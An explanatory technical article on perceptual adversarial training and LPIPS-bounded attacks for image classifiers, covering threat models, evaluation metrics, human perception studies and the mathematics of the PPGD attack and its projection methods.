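# Perceptual adversarial training and variation regularization for robustness to unseen attacks

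## Why robustness to one attack does not carry over to others

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) and variation regularization (VR) make image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories, harder to fool with kinds of tampering that were not used in their training. The tampered pictures, called adversarial examples, are altered so slightly that a person still sees the same object but the classifier gives a different answer. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

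The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. This protects the model against the attack used in training, but its protection against other attacks is uneven and sometimes close to zero.

### Adversarial training and its guarantee

Whether a classifier is robust depends on which changes an attacker may make to the image. The set of allowed changes is called a threat model. Most threat models have a bound, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original and altered images under some measure.

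Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals.

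Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). For a threat model that limits the change to each pixel value, one step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, then applies the projection Π, which returns the image to the permitted set if the step has left it. After a few steps in training, or a few hundred in testing, the result is a strong adversarial example. To test how strong, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks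 would do little better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

If the training succeeds, the loss is small for every change in S, so no permitted attack fools the model. The objective does not constrain the loss for changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues limited how much each pixel value could change and left broader notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

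### What the attacks change

Five attacks recur in the literature on unseen attacks, and they alter an image in quite different ways.

An **L∞ attack** may change every pixel value independently, each by at most ε. The common bound on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The change looks like faint noise.

An **L2 attack** limits the change to the image as a whole by keeping the square root of the summed squared changes below ε, so it can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common bound is 1. Neither the L2 nor the L∞ threat model contains the other. An L∞ change that alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum allowed has an L2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 bound, while an L2 change of length 1 could take a single value from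 0 to 1, which the L∞ bound rules out.

**StAdv** (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018, *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*) moves pixels instead of changing their colours. It gives every pixel of the new image a small displacement and takes the colour at the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels where that position falls between them. A penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements keeps the warp smooth. The attack has no L∞ or L2 bound, because shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible but produces a large L2 distance. In an online study, participants asked to pick the more realistic of an original and its warped version picked the warped one in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

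ReColorAdv applies one colour mapping to the whole image, so pixels that shared a colour before still share one afterwards. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) define the mapping on a grid of colours and interpolate between the grid points. They cap how far any colour may move and add a penalty that makes similar colours move in similar ways. The cap is about 25/255 in red-green-blue values, three times the usual L∞ allowance. They justify the larger cap by arguing that people notice a uniform shift less than scattered changes. The stronger version works in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

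The **JPEG attack** comes from Kang and colleagues. It converts small patches of the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, runs PGD on those coefficients under an L∞ bound, and converts the result back to pixels. Since each coefficient controls a wave-like pattern across a whole patch, the attack changes texture more than individual pixels.

Many evaluations of L∞ and L2 robustness use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of other designs, FAB and Square Attack, all with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

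### One model, very different scores

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), who introduced PAT in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a standard ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks with a bound of 8/255. The network correctly classified 86.8% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy). Its accuracy was 49.0% under L∞ attack, 54.5% under ReColorAdv, 19.2% under L2 attack and 4.8% under StAdv.

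The L∞-trained model scores higher against ReColorAdv than against the attack used in training because ReColorAdv at its usual bound is a weaker attack on such a model. It is more informative to compare L∞ training with training directly on each attack. A model trained on ReColorAdv kept 65.0% accuracy against it, and a model trained on StAdv kept 53.9% against StAdv. L∞ training falls about ten points short of this on recolouring and 49 points short on warping. It still gives some robustness to recolouring, since an undefended model kept only 0.4% against ReColorAdv.

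Laidlaw and Feizi had also found, in a smaller network, that L∞ training protects better against changes in colour than in shape. Their L∞-trained model kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 16.0% under StAdv, while their StAdv-trained model kept just 0.5% under L∞ attack. They suggest that this is because L∞ attacks and ReColorAdv both change each pixel separately, whereas StAdv moves features from one pixel to another. This conjecture is plausible, since moving the edge of a dark object by one pixel can turn a light pixel dark, a change far larger than the 8/255 bound. Exceeding the bound is not enough by itself to defeat the model, though, since ReColorAdv can also exceed it.

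Training against a stronger version of the same attack does not close the gap between robustness to that attack and robustness to others. Kang and colleagues trained models on ImageNet-100, photographs in 100 classes, with increasingly large L∞ bounds. Raising the bound from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the L∞ robustness score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score over six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. They take this to mean that the models fit the L∞ attack at the expense of robustness to other attacks. Clean accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, so part of the drop may just reflect a worse classifier. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), reports that training against elastic deformation, another smooth warp, can even lower robustness to other attacks.

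### Training on several attacks at once

Developers can broaden a model's robustness by training against several attacks. They can pick one at random for each step, minimize the average loss over all of them, or minimize the largest loss. In the min-max objective, this enlarges S to the union of the attacks' perturbation sets, and the guarantee covers only perturbations in that union.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried all three strategies on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv as the training attacks. They then tested the models with LPA, an attack bounded by a learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS, and none kept more than 1.1% accuracy. Accuracy under the training attacks also suffered. The model trained on the largest loss kept 25.7% under L∞ attack, about half of what L∞ training alone achieves. Kang and colleagues likewise found on ImageNet-100 that training against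 more attacks did not easily improve robustness to attacks left out of training.

Even if LPA is dismissed as exotic, defending against a list of more plausible attacks leaves gaps between them, as Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple case. For a grey image of two pixels with brightness 0.5 and 0.8, one threat model might allow each pixel to change by up to 0.03, and another might allow the whole image to darken or lighten uniformly by up to 10%. An attacker who darkens the image by 10%, to 0.45 and 0.72, and then raises the first pixel by 0.03, to 0.48, produces an image that neither threat model includes. It is outside the pixel-wise threat model because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, and outside the brightness threat model because the first pixel has lost 4% of its brightness and the second 10%.

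A CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept 53.6% accuracy under L∞ attack and 59.2% under ReColorAdv, but only 22.0% when the two were combined. Adding StAdv to the combination lowered accuracy to 5.7%. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a model on all three attacks combined, but it kept only 3.6% accuracy against that same combination.

### Two ways to sum up several attacks

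A single accuracy figure is not enough when a model is tested against several attacks, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi report two measures. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a given list. Unseen mean accuracy is the average accuracy over the listed attacks that were not used in training.

The two can differ greatly. The invented table below shows how a model trained on L∞ attacks does on ten images, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where the attack succeeds.

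| Image | L∞ (used in training) | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Right under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **60%** | **70%** | **10%** |

The unseen mean accuracy is (60 + 70) / 2 = 65%. The union accuracy is only 10%, because image 10 is the only one classified correctly under every attack. This is far below the lowest single score of 60% because the attacks succeed on different images, with ten successes spread over nine of the ten images. If they had all fallen on the same four images, union accuracy would have been 60%, the maximum possible, since it can't exceed the lowest single score.

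The real L∞-trained model above had a union accuracy of 1.0% over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv. Its mean accuracy on unseen attacks is 26.2% over L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, but Laidlaw and colleagues give 19.6%, which matches the average only if LPA, on which the model scored zero, is included as a fourth attack. Their averages for PAT exclude LPA because PAT trains on attacks of that kind, so the published unseen means for PAT and its rivals cover different sets of attacks.

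Union accuracy is suitable when the attacker can choose the best attack for each image. However, one very strong attack on the list can push it to zero and hide real differences between models on the other attacks. The unseen mean still shows those differences, but high accuracy on an easy attack can offset very low accuracy on a hard one.

### Two senses of "unseen"

In most of this literature, an unseen attack is one that the developers did not use during training. For example, StAdv is unseen for a model trained against L∞ attacks. An unseen attack may be stronger or weaker than the training attack, and the two threat models may overlap.

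*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which proposed VR, defines unforeseen attacks more strictly. It calls the threat model available in training the source and the one the attacker uses at test time the target. If the target lies inside the source, the adversary is foreseen, and success on the source guarantees success on the target because the worst loss over a smaller set cannot exceed the worst loss over a larger one. If the target strictly contains the source, the adversary is unforeseen. The worst loss on the target is then at least as high as on the source, but success on the source alone does not determine how much higher it is.

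An unforeseen adversary and an unseen attack can each occur without the other. A model trained on L∞ attacks at 8/255 and tested at 12/255 faces an unforeseen adversary, though the type of attack is the same. A model trained on L∞ and tested only on StAdv faces an unseen attack that fits neither of the strict definitions, because neither threat model contains the other. If the attacker may use either attack, the target is the union of the two threat models, so the adversary is unforeseen. Union accuracy measures this case when the training attack is one of those evaluated.

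Dai and colleagues object that PAT's training attack is the strongest in its evaluation and contains a large portion of the others. L∞ and recolouring attacks are unseen for PAT in the loose sense, but largely foreseen in the strict one. PAT's developers are unlikely to dispute this, since they wanted a training attack broad enough to cover most others in advance. Kang and colleagues use "unforeseen" in the looser sense, for any attack unknown to the designer of a defence.

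## Measuring image similarity with LPIPS

To cover noise, recolouring and warping with a single threat model, Laidlaw and colleagues started from what people can see. Their perceptual threat model contains every change to an image that a person would not notice. They define it with a true perceptual distance, d\*, which is how different two images look to people. An altered image x̃ belongs to the threat model of the original x if

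$$d^*(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon^*$$

where ε\* is the largest distance at which people still cannot tell the two images apart. This threshold may differ between images, since the same noise is easier to spot on a clear sky than on gravel. A sticker on a road sign is outside the perceptual threat model, because people notice it even though they still recognize the sign. PAT does not aim to defend against changes of that kind.

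Nobody can compute d\*. An attack has to check the distance at every step. On CIFAR-10, PAT takes ten steps on each of up to 50,000 training images in each of 100 passes through the data. That is up to 50 million comparisons, far too many for people to make, and people also cannot supply the gradients the attack needs.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace d\* with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance computed with a neural network. The resulting neural perceptual threat model (NPTM) contains all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. It approximates the perceptual threat model only as well as LPIPS approximates human judgement.

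### Comparing activations instead of pixels

Distances between pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a small L2 distance from the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of image classifiers.

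A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, turns an image into a series of grids, one per layer. Each position in a grid holds one number, called an activation, for each channel. Each channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. If two images produce similar activations, the network has found similar patterns in similar places.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by showing people a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asking which version was closer to the original. They measured how often each distance matched people's answers, where guessing would score 50%. L2 distance scored 63.2% and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, scored 63.1%. Distances based on the activations of AlexNet, a small classifier from 2012, scored 68.9%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so AlexNet's score was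 about halfway between those of L2 distance and a human judge.

AlexNet had been trained only to classify photographs, not to judge similarity. Some training still seems necessary, since networks with random weights did little better than the older measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict what is in an image gives a network features that also matter to human perception.

### Computing the distance

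The version of LPIPS used in PAT takes five steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at a few chosen layers.
2. At each position in each layer, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that its L2 norm becomes one.
3. Divide all the values in a layer by the square root of the layer's width times its height.
4. Join the values from all the layers into one long vector.
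5. Take the L2 distance between the vectors of the two images.

If ĝ<sub>l</sub>(x) stands for the activations of layer l after step 2, and w<sub>l</sub> and h<sub>l</sub> for the layer's width and height, the long vector is

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat{g}_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\;\ldots,\;\frac{\hat{g}_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right)$$

and the distance is

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

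Suppose a layer has two channels, and its activations at one pixel are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Both vectors have length 5, so step 2 turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = √0.08 ≈ 0.283.

If the altered image had produced (6, 8) instead, the distance would be zero, because (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8). LPIPS measures only changes in the proportions of the activations at a position, not in their overall strength.

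Step 3 matters once a layer has more than one position. In a two-by-two grid where only this position differs, dividing by √4 reduces the distance to 0.141. If all four positions differed by the same amount, the distance would be 0.283 again. Each layer therefore contributes a kind of average over its positions. Without step 3, AlexNet's first layer, which has about 3,000 positions for a typical ImageNet photograph, would far outweigh its fifth, which has 169.

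An LPIPS distance of 0.5, if spread evenly over five layers and all their positions, corresponds to turning every list by about 13 degrees. For comparison, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in directions about 16 degrees apart. Within the same bound, an attacker could also leave most of the image unchanged and turn the lists much further in one corner.

Laidlaw and colleagues compute the LPIPS distance from the outputs of AlexNet's first five ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero. In ResNet-50, the larger network they train as a classifier, they use the outputs of the four main groups of layers. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger structures, so the distance reflects both.

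### Differences from the original LPIPS

Unlike PAT's formula, the formula of Zhang and colleagues has no final square root, so the pixel above would contribute 0.08 instead of 0.283, and a PAT bound of 0.5 would become 0.25. It also multiplies each channel by a weight that they fitted to human judgements. PAT omits these weights to avoid collecting human judgements for each new network. Because of these differences, LPIPS values from other papers often can't be compared with PAT's bounds.

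Leaving out the weights makes little difference on some tests. For the outputs of real image-processing software, such as programs that sharpen or colour photographs, the weights raised AlexNet's agreement with people from 65.0% to only 65.3%.

The learned weights in LPIPS matter more when an image moves slightly. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) describes a test in which researchers shifted the original patches by two pixels, assuming this would not change people's answers. On a task about whether two patches look the same, the score of unweighted AlexNet LPIPS fell by about 7 points and that of the weighted version by about 3. Two older measures that compare images location by location fell by about 18. Unweighted LPIPS therefore tolerates small shifts much better than the older measures but less well than the weighted version, which is relevant to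 warping attacks such as StAdv.

### Testing LPIPS on adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested distortions such as blur, noise and compression. An adversarial example is different because an attacker has searched for it, so a distance that works for ordinary distortions might fail on it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ran their own study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

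Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. In most pairs, one image was an ImageNet-100 photograph and the other was an attacked version of it. The researchers made each attacked image against a classifier trained to resist that attack. Some pairs were identical images, and participants wrongly called 4.1% of these different.

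The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each. Five are the attacks on pixels, colours, positions and texture from the earlier literature, which Laidlaw and colleagues call narrow. The other two, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), are their own and search within an AlexNet LPIPS bound. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or roughly 670 answers for each attack and bound. (The paper also gives a figure of about 1,000 per bound, which doesn't fit that total.)

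The table shows each bound and the percentage of pairs that participants called different. The bounds have different units for different attacks, so only the percentages can be compared across rows. The L2 bounds assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| L2 | 2.35: 8% | 4.71: 12% | 9.41: 51% |
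| JPEG | 0.0625: 6% | 0.125: 16% | 0.25: 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025: 8% | 0.05: 17% | 0.1: 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03: 14% | 0.06: 42% | 0.12: 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these percentages with the average LPIPS distance of the pairs from each attack. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and nearly as high when it used a normally trained ResNet-50. Even when LPIPS used a network with random weights, it correlated with the percentages better than L2 distance did.

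The 0.94 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a larger bound makes an attack both more visible and more distant from the original. With three bounds per attack, almost any sensible distance would show some correlation. L2 distance benefits from the same effect but correlates less well, so the comparison between distances is better evidence for LPIPS than the 0.94 itself.

The correlation also concerns averages over many pairs, while an attack has to respect the bound on each image. Distances can vary a lot between images. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, L∞ attacks with a bound of 8/255 produced an average LPIPS of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07. *RAID* treats a low LPIPS value as evidence of low measured distortion, not as proof that people cannot see the change.

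### How well the bounds match

Laidlaw and colleagues intended bounds in the same column of the table to be about equally visible. At the medium bound, this roughly holds for four of the narrow attacks, which participants noticed in 11% to 17% of pairs, but not for ReColorAdv, which they noticed in 42%. Each figure is based on several hundred answers, so chance cannot explain the gap. ReColorAdv's small bound, noticed in 14% of pairs, would have matched the other attacks' medium bounds much better.

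This affects the results on ImageNet-100, because the evaluation commands in *perceptual-advex*, the code that Laidlaw and colleagues released, use the medium bounds. At those bounds, ReColorAdv changes images more visibly than the other narrow attacks do. A model's ReColorAdv accuracy, and therefore its union accuracy, may be lower than with properly matched bounds. Comparisons between models are still fair because they are all tested against the same attack, but the recoloured images cannot accurately be described as imperceptible.

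*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that colour attacks are easier to see than their designers assume. In the study, 346 participants rated images from three colour attacks and three attacks based on diffusion models, a kind of image generator, and none of the six produced imperceptible changes. These attacks have no fixed limit on pixel changes, so the result does not carry over directly to ReColorAdv at a small bound.

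PPGD and LPA test LPIPS more directly, since AlexNet LPIPS bounds them both. At a bound of 0.5, participants noticed LPA in 27% of pairs and PPGD in 9%. This may be because PPGD often stops well short of the bound, or because LPA finds changes that people notice but that increase LPIPS only slightly. The published averages aren't enough to tell which, but in either case an LPIPS bound alone does not determine how visible an attack will be.

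The study used only photographs from ImageNet-100, so it does not show how visible the same attacks are on CIFAR-10's tiny images. Laidlaw and colleagues took their bounds for CIFAR-10 from earlier work.

### Why one LPIPS bound can cover several attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer LPIPS to L∞ or L2 distance mainly because it assigns similar distances to attacks that are similarly visible. They generated images with all five narrow attacks on ImageNet-100 and measured each image's distance from its original. The L∞ and L2 distances differed widely between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were close together.

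Adversarial training needs one bound large enough for every attack it should cover. ReColorAdv's medium bound of 0.06 lets a colour value move by 6% of its range, or about 15/255, so an L∞ bound that covers it must also allow independent noise of roughly that size in every pixel. Participants noticed L∞ noise in 39% of pairs even at 8/255. Experiments with large L∞ bounds by Kang and colleagues suggest that training on such heavy noise would make the classifier much worse. If the attacks all have similar LPIPS distances, a moderate LPIPS bound can cover them without allowing far more visible changes.

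LPIPS probably does not work equally well for every kind of change. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could put L-p attacks and Wasserstein attacks on a common scale, and concluded that it could not. Wasserstein attacks limit how much pixel intensity an attacker moves across the image, and how far. The study is small but bears directly on the argument for LPIPS.

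Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how far an image must shift, rotate, change size or change lighting before people notice, and compared these thresholds with those implied by several leading neural image distances. None of the distances matched the human thresholds for all four changes. Even a distance that ranks distortions well overall can set the visibility threshold too high for one kind of change and too low for another. A single bound ε then allows visible changes of one kind while excluding invisible changes of another.

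Colour is probably one such mismatch. Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026), in *Chroma Clues*, added random noise to either the brightness or the colour channels of a photograph and found that brightness noise raised LPIPS much more. *CHROMA* (2026) likewise reports that LPIPS responds unevenly to changes in the relationship between colour channels. An LPIPS bound may therefore allow fairly large colour changes.

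It is unclear whether this is a fault. People are also less sensitive to fine colour detail than to fine brightness detail, and Uhlenbrock and colleagues did not compare LPIPS with human viewers. Their noise also changed pixels independently, while ReColorAdv shifts whole areas of colour together. Allowing larger colour changes could even help PAT defend against ReColorAdv, since the model would train on stronger recolourings, though the threat model would then match human vision less closely.

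The NPTM does not depend on LPIPS in particular, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that other neural distances would also work. Researchers have since fitted other distances more closely to human judgements, though *CLPIPS* (2026) argues that these still do not fully match the judgements people make in specific tasks. A replacement would also have to withstand deliberate attack, since *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that tiny pixel changes can produce a large LPIPS distance between images that look alike.

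### Which network computes the distance

LPIPS needs a network to supply the activations. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if the classifier under attack supplies them, and externally bounded if a separate, fixed network does. They use AlexNet as the external network because it matched the participants' answers best.

A self-bounded distance saves computation because it needs no second network, but it changes with every update to the classifier's weights, and so does the set of images within the bound. In principle, the classifier's activations could become more sensitive to changes in the image during training, which would leave fewer images within the bound and make the attack easier to resist. An external distance stays the same throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues trained models with each kind of distance, and the choice affects how robust the models are.

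The tests use AlexNet to compute LPIPS distance, so the permitted changes to a given image do not depend on the classifier being tested, and scores can be compared across classifiers. Scores from self-bounded attacks are not comparable, because two classifiers are tested on different sets of images even if the bound is the same number.

The scale of LPIPS distances also depends on the network used to compute them. On ImageNet-100, AlexNet distances are about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, so Laidlaw and colleagues set the AlexNet bound to 0.5 and the corresponding self-bounded one to 0.25. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the average distance over their L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained by PAT.

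Adjusting the bounds in this way does not make the two kinds of attack equally strong. A PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 kept 39.6% accuracy under self-bounded LPA at 0.25, but only 4.2% under AlexNet-bounded LPA at 0.5, with the same method of keeping the image within the bound. This is probably because the self-bounded attack must limit changes to the activations the classifier uses to make its prediction, while the AlexNet-bounded attack can change them freely as long as AlexNet's activations stay close to those for the original image. High accuracy under a self-bounded attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

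"AlexNet" also refers to two different networks in these experiments. The one that reached a correlation of 0.94 was trained on ImageNet, and Laidlaw and colleagues use it for ImageNet-100. For CIFAR-10, they use an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, which they did not compare with human judgements.

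## Building an attack within an LPIPS bound

To attack a classifier within an LPIPS bound, one has to find an image that raises the classifier's loss as far as possible while staying close to the original. Written as an optimization problem, this is

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(f(\tilde{x}),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\tilde{x})=\lVert\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

Here f is the classifier, and φ gives the vector of activations that LPIPS compares. The weights of the classifier and of the LPIPS network stay fixed during the attack.

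For L, Laidlaw and colleagues use the margin loss,

$$L(f(\tilde{x}),y)=\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(\tilde{x})-z_y(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where z<sub>i</sub> is the classifier's raw score, or logit, for class i, and y is the correct class. If a photograph of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin loss is −1.8. It turns positive as soon as a wrong class overtakes the right one, which is also when the attack succeeds.

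### Why the usual method does not carry over

PGD's step and projection both have simple formulas for L∞ and L2 bounds. The best small step follows the sign of the gradient for L∞ and the gradient itself for L2. To project onto an L∞ bound, PGD clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. For L2, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

Neither shortcut works for LPIPS. Two pixel changes of the same size can produce very different LPIPS distances, so the gradient alone does not give the best step. Halving a change need not halve its distance, so simple rescaling does not give an exact projection. The permitted set may not be convex, so the average of two permitted images could lie outside the bound. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that projections with a simple formula are rare beyond the most common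 L-p distances.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two attacks to address this problem. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) approximates both operations of PGD. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) allows the image to exceed the bound during the search, with a penalty, and projects it back only at the end.

### The best step in PPGD

Over a short distance, a neural network behaves almost linearly. PPGD uses this to find the step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS distance η from the current image.

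Let J be the Jacobian of φ at the current image. This is a matrix with one column for each pixel value, which records how fast every entry of φ changes as that pixel value changes. A small change δ then alters φ by about Jδ and raises the loss by about (∇L)<sup>⊤</sup>δ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The best step therefore solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;(\nabla L)^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert J\delta\rVert_2\le\eta$$

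The approximate loss keeps growing as the step gets longer, so the best step uses the whole allowance and ‖Jδ‖ equals η. At that point, the gradient of the loss must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint. Otherwise a sideways move along the edge of the permitted region would raise the loss further. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers. The gradient of ‖Jδ‖² is 2J<sup>⊤</sup>Jδ, so for some number c,

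$$J^{\top}J\,\delta=c\,\nabla L,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad\delta=c\,(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L$$

Putting this δ into ‖Jδ‖ = η fixes the value of c and gives the best step:

$$\delta^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L}{\lVert J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L\rVert_2}$$

The formula assumes that every possible change to the pixels alters LPIPS at least slightly, since J<sup>⊤</sup>J has no inverse otherwise.

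An image of two pixels shows the effect. Suppose J is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 10), so LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first, and the loss gradient is (1, 1), so both pixels matter equally to the classifier. Then J<sup>⊤</sup>J is diag(1, 100), and multiplying the gradient by its inverse gives (1, 0.01). The denominator is the length of (1, 0.1), about 1.005, so the best step is

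$$\delta^{*}\approx\eta\,(0.995,\;0.00995)$$

This step puts nearly all of the change into the first pixel, where LPIPS is less sensitive, and raises the loss by about 1.005η. A step of the same LPIPS size along the plain gradient would change each pixel by 0.0995η and raise the loss by 0.199η, about a fifth as much.

### Computing the step without the matrix

For a real image, J<sup>⊤</sup>J is far too large to invert at every step. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the matrix has about 23 billion entries.

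PPGD avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations step by step. The system here is J<sup>⊤</sup>Jδ = ∇L. The method never needs the matrix itself, only its product with one vector v at a time, and PPGD obtains each product in two stages:

1. To find Jv, move the image a tiny distance h = 0.001 along v and see how much φ changes: Jv ≈ (φ(x̃ + hv) − φ(x̃)) / h. This is a finite difference.
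2. To multiply the result by J<sup>⊤</sup>, hold Jv fixed, take its dot product with φ(x̃), and use backpropagation to find the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels. This gradient is J<sup>⊤</sup>Jv.

In the two-pixel example, conjugate gradients starts from zero, and its first iteration gives (0.0198, 0.0198), which still points along the plain gradient. The second gives (1, 0.01), which is exactly the right direction. In general, the method may need as many iterations as there are unknowns. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five, so for an image with thousands of pixel values they only approximate the best step.

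PPGD then uses another finite difference to estimate the LPIPS length of the result and rescales the result to length η. The attack starts from the original image plus a little random noise. At each step it computes the loss gradient, finds the approximate best step, adds it to the image and projects the image back if it has left the bound. The tests use 40 steps. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly replaces the image with the step instead of adding the step to it, but the text describes the addition correctly.

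### Two ways to project

Both attacks need a way to bring an image back within the bound when its LPIPS distance from the original exceeds ε. Laidlaw and colleagues describe two, one based on Newton's method and the other on bisection.

The Newton projection looks for a permitted image close to the current one. It computes the excess distance r = d(x̃, x) − ε and the gradient of r with respect to the pixels, then moves the image against that gradient:

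$$\tilde{x}\leftarrow\tilde{x}-\frac{r+s}{\lVert\nabla r\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla r$$

If LPIPS were linear, one update would reduce the distance to ε − s. Setting s = 0.01 puts this target slightly inside the bound, which helps the method finish. Since LPIPS is not linear, the projection repeats the update, usually two or three times, until the image is within the bound.

Bisection searches only along the straight line between the original and the attacked image. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the LPIPS distance crosses ε, and repeats. Ten rounds locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The method needs no gradients, but it shrinks the change to every pixel by the same factor.

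The two-pixel example shows why this matters. Suppose an attack has changed the pixels by 0.4 and 0.06. With J = diag(1, 10), the LPIPS distance is √(0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.72, and the loss has risen by 0.46. For a bound of 0.5, the two methods give:

| | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | LPIPS distance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Newton, two updates | 0.398 | 0.029 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
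| Bisection | 0.277 | 0.042 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

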